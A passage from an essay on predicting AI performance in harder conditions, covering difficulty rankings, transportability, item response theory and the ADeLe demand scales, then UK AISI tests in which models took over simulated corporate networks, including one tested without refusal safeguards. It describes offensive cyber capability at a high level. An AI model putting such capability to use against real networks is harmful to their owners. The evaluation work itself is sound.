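Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested that expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. (This is not the Zhou group that ran the τ-bench experiment.) The models did sums, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and edited text, with 15 wordings of the instructions for each type of task. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, then used a survey to convert these measures into a difficulty score, the percentage of people that respondents would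 expect to fail.

All the models got fewer answers right as difficulty rose, so the human ranking of difficulty was broadly right on average. But hardly any model had a range of easy questions on which it could be trusted. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. It was, however, almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

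This is less damaging to the ordering assumption than it sounds. Suppose one model gets 70% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, and its successor gets 70% and 50%. All the improvement is on hard questions, but both models still do better on the easy ones, as the assumption requires. The results do contradict the stronger belief that a model able to solve hard problems will *always* solve easy ones. The ordering assumption implies only that a model with a 50% success rate on hard questions will get at least 50% of easy ones right.

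Zhou and colleagues found that some wordings broke the general trend, working well for hard questions but producing more errors on easy ones. Someone who chose a wording because it worked on a hard problem could therefore get worse answers to simple ones.

These models are now old, and the study left out any that used tools or reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The problem therefore outlasted the original models, but we can't tell how common it was in the newer ones because the failures were hand-picked.

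*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test made entirely of questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in families of four, each built around one original question. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple to explain, that people could do it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would seem absurd.

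Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and all scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related questions, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

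A model cannot succeed on every try more often than it succeeds on at least one. Some of the drop from the single-try score to the every-try score is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time, so a drop of this kind doesn't show that the repeated questions were harder.

The test can't measure how often models fail everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues sought out questions that models got wrong. The results may also become outdated quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had made significant progress on the test in the previous six months.

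Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues contrast failures on simple tasks with achievements such as gold-medal performance in a programming contest. But the contest requires far more reasoning than counting mugs does, and little or no eyesight, so we can't use the ordering assumption to rank the two tasks. People tend to call counting mugs easier because most of them see well without effort and don't notice that the task demands anything. It would be much harder for a model with poor vision, and more time to reason might not help the model see the steam.

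Even "vision" may be too broad a category. *HumanSightBench* (2026) measured visual skills separately and found that counting accuracy ranged only from 4.6% to 27.5% across models, even as their overall accuracy rose. GPT-6 Astra trailed Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour, and no model led on every skill. A good overall vision score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can count stock reliably.

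People and models can also rank questions the same way by difficulty but differ in how much their scores drop on the harder ones. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of questions about whether things were within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra also did worse on the distance questions, but its score fell only from 94.2% to 85.6%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, anyone who used the human scores to predict the model's drop would have expected it to be nearly twice as large.

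### Ranking conditions for the system itself

The reasoning about floors and ceilings still holds, because it needs only a ranking that is right for the system under test. The ranking doesn't have to come from people. *TriPhysBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, grades its questions by how much information a model must acquire before it can work out the answer. All six models scored lower at each step from easy to medium to hard. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 0.707 on easy questions and 0.401 on hard ones.

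Another option is to use a language model as the reference, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) does. Of its 107 valid items, 51 could be certified for use in the test with Qwen3-14B as the reference, 38 with Phi-4-reasoning, and 32 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Using a model avoids human assumptions about what is easy, but the result still depends on which model is used.

The most direct method is to rank conditions by how often the system fails in them, as long as the ranking comes before the results it is meant to predict. The council could rank its rooms by the system's failures in January's meetings and check whether the order holds in February. It should repeat the check when the supplier updates the system, because a new version may recognise speech better but lose track of a meeting sooner.

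Even a good ranking will probably have exceptions. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, examined whether models that did well on one problem also did well on the rest. Among 177 problems on which six models' scores varied, 73% showed a positive correlation between models' scores on that problem and their scores on the others. On the remaining 27%, models that were stronger elsewhere did not tend to score higher. With only six models, some of those exceptions are probably due to chance, but all of them would be hard to explain with a single scale of difficulty.

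Exceptions matter less if evaluators can say how large they get. Suppose that harder conditions never raise the success rate by more than some amount *δ*. The ordering assumption then becomes

*p*(*d*) ≤ *p*(*c*) + *δ*

Suppose *δ* is five percentage points. If the clerk accepts 95% of minutes from the quiet room, the ceiling for the hall rises from 95% to 100% and no longer excludes anything, though it excluded almost nothing before. If the clerk accepts only 10% from the quiet room, the ceiling for the hall is 15%, which is still low enough to deter the council. If the clerk accepts 80% from the hall, the floor for the quiet room is 75%, which is still useful. Success in hard conditions and failure in easy ones therefore remain informative when the ranking is slightly wrong.

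People who argue that a system is safe because it fails under the best conditions assume that it would also fail under worse ones. They also need to have found the conditions that are best for that system. An evaluator who tested Gemini 4 Carbon on ShellBench only at high effort, believing that to be its most favourable setting, would have underestimated its best performance.

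## What must be known to predict performance in harder conditions?

If the ordering assumption holds, success in easy conditions puts an upper limit on success in harder ones, but no lower limit. A forecast therefore requires more information. This could be knowledge that the change in conditions makes no difference to how the system succeeds, its results on a sample from the harder conditions, how much ability it has to spare, or how quickly its success rate falls as tasks become more demanding.

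Medicine has long had the same problem. *Making trials matter*, a paper on clinical trials, distinguishes efficacy (whether a treatment can work) from effectiveness (whether it does work in normal practice). Researchers studying efficacy choose a well-resourced setting, enforce the treatment strictly, and often leave out patients who forget their pills or have another illness that might dilute the effect. Researchers studying effectiveness take nearly everyone who has the condition and let doctors apply the treatment as flexibly as they usually would.

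A capability test with clear tasks, good tools and a generous budget resembles an efficacy trial. Such tests are useful because sloppy conditions can hide a drug's real effect or a model's real capability. However, readers misinterpret the result when they treat it as a measure of effectiveness in ordinary use.

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2011) argued that randomised trials and several other kinds of study justify "efficacy claims". Joyce and Cartwright apply this point to schools in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*. A trial of a teaching method can support the claim "It worked", but a head teacher needs to know "It will work here", and the trial gives little basis for that. Researchers usually try to infer the second claim from the first through a general one, "It works". Joyce and Cartwright think this route is unrealistic and want researchers to study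 directly what a good local prediction requires.

Suppose a travel insurer is considering an AI system that reads the receipts customers send with their claims. The supplier's test shows that the system read the supplier's receipts, but the insurer wants to know whether it will read receipts that customers photographed in taxis.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, are more hopeful about transferring results between settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions. They define *transportability* as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population in which researchers can only observe. They complain that most writers on the subject list threats, or things that might go wrong, and rarely state what must be true for the transfer to work. Researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state an assumption,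 so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

These two positions are closer than they look. Pearl and Bareinboim can say which facts about the new setting would justify the transfer, but somebody still has to find those facts, which is the local work Joyce and Cartwright ask for.

### When the change makes no difference

Suppose all the supplier's test receipts were on white paper and many of the insurer's customers get yellow ones. If the colour of the paper doesn't affect how the system reads, its success rate on white receipts also holds for yellow ones. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) calls this simplest case "direct transport".

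Pearl and Bareinboim's models contain an equation for each outcome, listing everything that directly affects it. Leaving a factor out is a factual claim that changing it will not change the outcome as long as everything in the equation stays the same. The insurer could test this claim by recolouring the same scans and comparing the results. Comparing white receipts from London with yellow ones from Rome would be much less informative, because the language would change along with the paper.

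The insurer doesn't need to know what happens inside the network. Voudouris and colleagues point out that researchers can establish what affects a system's behaviour without explaining the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism can still help. For example, if the software turns every picture black and white before the network receives it, colour can affect performance only by changing the contrast.

It is easy to forget the condition that everything in the equation stays the same. Yellow paper may make no difference in a bright scan but make grey print illegible in a dim photograph. Testing in good light would then lead the insurer to conclude wrongly that paper colour doesn't matter in bad light, so it should repeat at least part of the colour test in dim light.

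People can also be wrong about how a system succeeds. A language model that answered an exam question from memory may fail a new one of equal difficulty.

### Reweighting the results

Blur obviously does make a difference. Suppose the system gets the total right on 98% of clean scans and 60% of blurred photographs. To predict its success rate for a new mix of the two, the insurer can start from an identity. Let *z* stand for the type of receipt, *P*(*z*) for its share of the test, and *P*(success | *z*) for the success rate on that type. The overall test score is then

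*P*(success) = Σ *P*(success | *z*) × *P*(*z*)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. With asterisks for the insurer's own customers, their overall success rate is

*P*\*(success) = Σ *P*\*(success | *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

So far this is only arithmetic. Now assume that the system does equally well on a given type of receipt wherever it comes from, so that *P*\*(success | *z*) = *P*(success | *z*). Substituting gives the reweighting formula:

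*P*\*(success) = Σ *P*(success | *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

The success rates come from the test and the shares come from the place of use. Pearl and Bareinboim's version predicts the effect of an intervention *x* on an outcome *y*:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

The "do" means the experimenter sets *x* rather than just observing it. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* calls this kind of correction "recalibration".

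For the receipts, the formula gives very different forecasts for the same system:

| Source of receipts | Share blurred | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's test | 5% | 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% | 96.1% |
| Insurer's customers | 50% | 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% | 79% |
| Fraudster who sends only blurred photographs | 100% | 1 × 60% | 60% |

The 96.1% correctly describes the supplier's test, but it is a bad forecast for the insurer because only one test receipt in 20 was blurred. If the supplier publishes the 98% and the 60% separately, the insurer can work out its own figure by counting how many of its customers' photographs are blurred, without checking the totals on them. The insurer can't do this if the supplier publishes only the average.

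The success rate for each type must be based on enough cases to be reliable. In the τ-bench experiment, for example, GPT-4o played the customer and hardly ever sent the short messages that were common among real people. A retailer that reweighted the simulated conversations to match real ones would be relying heavily on a few, perhaps unusual, conversations.

The fraudster's 60% also depends on him picking his blurred photographs at random. "Blurred" covers everything from a slight wobble to an unreadable smear. If he experiments until he finds the kind of blur that turns a 3 into an 8, the success rate could fall far below 60%, because he has changed the mix within the category and the assumption behind the formula is false. Dividing the category into light and heavy blur would help a little, but he can keep looking for a weakness that the insurer's categories don't capture.

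The formula also fails for any condition that nobody has sampled. Suppose 10% of the insurer's receipts are handwritten but the test contained none, so there is no measured value of *P*(success | handwritten) to put into the formula. If the system gets 79% of the other receipts right, its overall success rate could be anything from 71.1% (if it fails on every handwritten receipt) to 81.1% (if it gets them all right). That range may be narrow enough for the insurer, but a company that handles only handwritten receipts would learn nothing from the test, because its success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

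### Ability to spare

Without a sample from the harder conditions, the insurer might rely on a margin. Engineers judge whether a bridge is safe in a storm by finding out how much load it can take and comparing that with the load the storm adds. Knowing that the bridge once held a lorry on a calm day isn't enough. A score of 98% on clean scans isn't enough either, because the system might be reading those scans easily, or a little blur might make it fail.

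To measure the margin, the insurer could make its test harder until the system starts to fail. Suppose it gradually blurs the same scans and finds that the system gets at least 95% right until the blur reaches eight pixels. If customers' photographs rarely have more than five pixels of blur, the margin is three pixels, and slightly more camera shake shouldn't matter.

To predict whether the system can cope with bad light, the insurer would also have to know how much of that three-pixel margin bad light uses up, and there may be no sensible way to express darkness in pixels of blur. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives a numerical example. A system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system has three levels to spare on the third ability but is two levels short on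 the second, so the paper's method would predict failure.

Sometimes a surplus in one ability can make up for a shortage in another. Zhou and colleagues mention recognising a person, which can be done from the face or the voice, so being good at recognising voices helps when the picture is noisy. Similarly, if the printed total on a receipt is smudged, a receipt reader that is good at arithmetic may be able to add up the items, but that won't help when the whole receipt is out of focus. A margin is therefore useful only if the evaluator knows which abilities the harder conditions require and can measure the conditions and the system on the same scale.

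### Drawing a curve

Psychologists have been putting people and test questions on a common scale for decades, using *item response theory*. Its usual formula gives the probability that somebody with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. As questions get harder, it falls along an S-shaped *logistic curve*, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The number *a* sets how steep the fall is. When *a* is very large, the person gets almost every question below their ability level right and almost every question above it wrong.

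The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each extra level of difficulty divides the odds by the same number, e^*a*. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of tasks at demand level 2 and 88% at level 3. Its odds are 19 to 1 at level 2 and about 7.3 to 1 at level 3, so one level divides them by about 2.6. Dividing twice more gives a forecast for level 5:

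| Demand level | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (tested) | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 3 (tested) | 7.3 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 (forecast) | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |
| 5 (forecast) | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |

A straight line through the two test scores drops seven points per level and gives a forecast of 74% at level 5. The line and the logistic curve both fit the two scores perfectly, so the scores can't show which is right. The logistic forecast of 52% depends on the curve keeping its shape outside the tested range. A test at level 4 would be a good way to check, because the logistic curve predicts 74% there and the straight line predicts 81%.

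The calculation also goes badly wrong when the scores are close to 100%. Here are two imaginary systems:

| | True rate at level 2 | True rate at level 3 | Forecast for level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97% |
| System B | 99.9% | 99.0% | 49% |

With 200 tasks at level 3, the evaluators would expect one failure from system A and two from system B, so one bad task or lucky guess could change the forecast from near-certain success to about a 50% chance of success. If a system fails no tasks at either level, its scores are compatible with both a gradual decline and a sudden drop just beyond level 3. A test on which a system fails some tasks can therefore be more useful for predicting performance in harder conditions than one on which it fails none.

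Some influences on success help most at a moderate level. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option pays best on average, at $15 against $10 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so success requires a moderate appetite for risk. In experiments with six model families, predictions were better when they took account of such tendencies as well as capabilities. If pressure or a confusing request makes a system more cautious, a curve fitted only to task difficulty will not capture the effect.

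### Where difficulty comes from

To forecast from the curve, the insurer has to know where the harder conditions lie on the horizontal axis. Many applications of item response theory to AI get that position from a table of which systems passed which questions, by estimating each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question counts as difficult if many of the systems failed it.

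Voudouris and colleagues object that these difficulty scores only summarise past performance. Two questions with the same score may be hard for different reasons, and the score doesn't show researchers how to write another question that is equally hard. The estimates also shift when researchers add stronger systems to the comparison or remove weaker ones, even though a system's capability can't depend on which other systems were tested.

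This objection is especially serious for predictions, because the insurer can place handwritten receipts on the curve only after it has seen systems try to read them.

Voudouris and colleagues accept the use of item response theory when researchers have an independent reason for calling a task difficult. Psychologists who study working memory, for example, can use theory to predict that a list will be harder to recall when the distracting items are the same as the ones to be remembered but in a different order. The statistics then make the measurement more precise. Voudouris and colleagues also mention the linear logistic test model, an older extension of item response theory that calculates a question's difficulty from its demands, so researchers can apply it to questions that nobody has answered yet.

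Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to predict performance on tasks that are too dangerous to test. Evaluators would find harmless tasks that share the relevant demands, measure how success changes as those demands grow, and extrapolate to the dangerous task. Engineers similarly don't need to test a material to catastrophic failure to estimate how much force it can withstand. Voudouris and colleagues admit that identifying the shared demands will be hard. If the dangerous task also requires something that none of the harmless ones do, such as laboratory skills, the extrapolation will overestimate the chance of success.

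### Eighteen scales for demands

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), introduced by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to measure demands independently. Zhou also led the 2024 study of easy and hard questions. *Nature* published the ADeLe work on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

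Zhou and colleagues wrote scoring guides for 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. Of the other two, one measures how long a question would take a competent person, and the other measures how unusual the question is, which helps to detect answers from memory. In one of their examples, a story about a girl who looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, might score 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

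The scales are also meant to be comparable, so that a 4 on one is equivalent to a 4 on another. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a general rule, a question is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who could answer it, and each further level multiplies the size of the group by ten. The scales therefore still depend on what people find hard. But a model gets 18 separate scores instead of a place on a single ranking of difficulty, so the scores can show that it is strong where people are weak.

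Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, because rating them by hand would take far too long. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. All five people were members of the research team, so outsiders might agree less.

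For each model and scale, Zhou and colleagues then plotted success against demand and fitted a logistic curve. They kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, so that failing a hard calculation, for example, wouldn't count as a lack of scientific knowledge. They defined the model's ability as the demand level at which the curve crosses 50% success. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science, so it should get about half the questions right at that level and more at lower levels.

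This kind of ability score depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama got 62% of the selected science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions to the test would pull that average below 40%, but it wouldn't change Llama's success rate at each level or its ability score of 4.3. The curves also help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

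### How well do the demand levels predict?

Zhou and colleagues went on to train a simple statistical model to predict, from the demand levels alone, whether a given AI would answer a given question correctly. They compared it with two rivals that worked from the text of the question: a language model that they had trained for the purpose, and a method based on averages of word meanings. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a question that the AI gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages across 15 AI models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, were:

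| Predictor's basis | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor using demand levels did no better than the language model, though it took seconds to train rather than about 300 hours. It increasingly outperformed the language model as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

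But the decline from 0.84 to 0.75 is also a reason for caution, and it was larger for some of the best models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to their collection of questions, which had too few very hard ones and lacked many combinations of demands. They expect a broader collection to improve the predictions, which seems plausible but remains a conjecture.

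Microsoft gives a more flattering summary, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 was GPT-4o's AUROC on *familiar* tasks. AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct, so Microsoft may be using "accuracy" loosely. If Microsoft does mean that share, 88% should be compared with about 71%, the accuracy of always predicting success, because GPT-4o answered about 71% of the preprint's questions correctly.

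The scarcity of hard questions also affects the curves. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the results didn't show at what level their success would fall to zero. Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success reaches zero by level 20, and gave this assumption half the total weight in fitting each curve. This may be a reasonable way to get a stable ability score, but a forecast for level 7 or 8 would depend heavily on the assumption, and no AI has answered a level-20 question to test it.

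The "new" benchmarks also did not test very adverse conditions. Zhou and colleagues used text questions with definite answers that a computer could check, and excluded those that GPT-4o rated as highly ambiguous, highly subjective or probably wrongly marked. Excluding them was sensible for measuring abilities, but vague requests are one of the adverse conditions that matter most in practice. The collection also had few questions that required interaction, and none with an opponent who adapted to the AI. The results therefore support using demand levels to predict success on an unfamiliar exam, but are much weaker evidence about an agent dealing with an evasive customer.

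### Time as a measure of demand

A simpler approach puts all tasks on one scale, the time they take a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Like an ability score in ADeLe, it is a point on a curve of success against demand.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this to hacking. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber ...". The tasks in that suite are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI says the results don't show how the models would fare against defended systems in the real world.

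The condition matters because tasks that take people equally long can require different abilities. One 16-minute task may need patience and another insight. AISI accepts that the same tasks aren't always hard for models and people. An alert defender might add only a few minutes to an expert's attack but force the attacker to work unnoticed, a skill that a self-contained exercise doesn't test. The scale is also rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

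By 2026 AISI's tests had become too easy to show how sharply models' success would fall on longer tasks. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Even with the token limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. The low token limit is partly a remedy for scores near 100%. Without it, AISI says, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons at all. AISI therefore makes the conditions less favourable so that it can see some failures, but the results understate what the models can do with more tokens.

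People also often extrapolate time horizons to future models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. By AISI's calculation, results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. AISI's February estimate looked robust, because leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. A trend that passes several checks against existing data may still not predict the next model's performance. A trend across models also doesn't show how any one model would perform in a harder setting.

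### Making the forecast before the test

Evaluators can test whether they know enough by predicting results and checking the predictions. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a formal version for regulators. A developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator then prepares different tests of the same kind of task, with a wider range of inputs, and describes them to the developer without letting it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each one. If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its original results generalise, and the regulator has a reason to ask for more testing or closer monitoring.

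Predicting better than chance may be too low a bar. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If the developer can't predict better than this group, it has learned little of use from its own tests.

Chan also considers the objection that the regulator could skip the predictions and just run the wider tests. If the model does well on all of them, that may be reassuring enough, even if some results are surprising. Perhaps nobody can predict these results well, in which case there would be little point in grading each developer separately.

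The predictions are most useful for conditions that the tests can't reach. Suppose the insurer uses its curve for blur to forecast a 52% success rate on very blurred photographs, then tests 200 of them and gets 50%. It now has some reason to trust the curve for slightly blurrier photographs. If it gets 20%, those photographs probably differ from the earlier ones in some way besides blur, such as glare or creases, and the insurer should identify the difference before relying on the curve again. If it had run the test without a forecast, it would have learned the success rate on those 200 photographs, but not whether its method of predicting worked.

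## What happened when AI systems were tested in harder conditions?

In April 2026 AISI said that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. By December AISI had tested several newer models and built a much harder network, which gives some idea of whether its caution was justified. The best evidence about adverse conditions comes from other researchers, who kept an AI system the same and made its conditions worse.

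### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview took over the company network that AISI calls The Last Ones, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 of the attack's 32 steps across all ten attempts, which means the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Counting only completed attacks would have hidden how close the two models were.

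AISI expected that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models from one another or show trends. It planned to build hardened networks, where the ways in are closed beforehand, and others where somebody watches for intruders and responds to what they do.

In May, AISI published results for a later version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial plant, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but nobody had seen a model complete Cooling Tower before.

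A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, so AISI's caution in April about the earlier failure now looks wise, although this success doesn't prove that the older checkpoint could have done it. AISI points out that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of a model, even without a new product release. A claim that Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower would therefore need to specify the checkpoint.

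### Zero Energy

The harder network is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. In the earlier tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network has stronger security controls and no such route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic protection software on the machines.

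AISI told three OpenAI models to take control of the research part of the network and gave them no further help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in her title refers to the fastest run.

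AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong, and two Astra models were the first to solve it. One reason may be that they treated the network as a research problem, running experiments and building their own tools as they went, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. A forecast based on how earlier models worked through known kinds of weakness would not have anticipated this approach.

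Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work, which some news stories compared with the model's five hours, were spent building the network. Nobody has reported how long human experts would take to break into it. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Without a common scale of demand, the two networks can't be placed on the same curve.

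### How hard was the hardened network?

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. Its protection software worked automatically, but no person or AI was watching for attacks or responding to them. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

AISI also set up a router incorrectly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models began with more access to internal systems than it had intended, though without any login details. AISI calls this starting point "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore weaker evidence of whether a model can break in from outside than of what it can do once inside.

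In other ways, a real network might be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no forgotten old machines and no employees to make mistakes. It was also small, so an attacker had fewer ways in but less to search through. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

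The ordering assumption can't rank Zero Energy against a neglected office network with an alert security team, because the office is less hardened but more closely monitored. Haigh says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Both statements are reasonable because they concern different networks.

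AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, which was another favourable condition for an attacker. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for vetted security users. Safeguards may only mask the ability, like the content filter discussed earlier, so AISI's result is relevant if somebody steals the model or gets past its safeguards. But it doesn't predict how often an ordinary customer's request for a cyberattack would succeed.

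The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair if it refers to the effort put into the test, since better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide might each improve the results. But the perfect record is not a floor on success against a network with active defenders. If the ordering assumption holds, success on Zero Energy sets a floor only for easier networks.

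### What the sequence shows

| Network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
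| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model in the table attempted both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so the results can't show whether the April version of Mythos Preview would have succeeded on the harder network. The GPT-6 models' success shows that at least one AI system could succeed on a hardened network by November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI made no mistake in April, because it left open whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A claim that AI couldn't break into hardened networks might have been correct then and out of date within seven months. AISI's question is still partly open, because nobody was defending Zero Energy.

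GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the conditions in which the Astra models succeeded, but AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

This difference was much smaller on easier tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on tasks that isolate particular hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On finding and exploiting weaknesses, they scored 100% and 85%. It would be hard to predict from these scores that Astra would solve Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol in none. Part of the reason may be that a long attack depends on many steps succeeding. A model with an independent 94% chance at each of 32 steps would complete them all about 14% of the time, which is still above Sol's 0% on Zero Energy.

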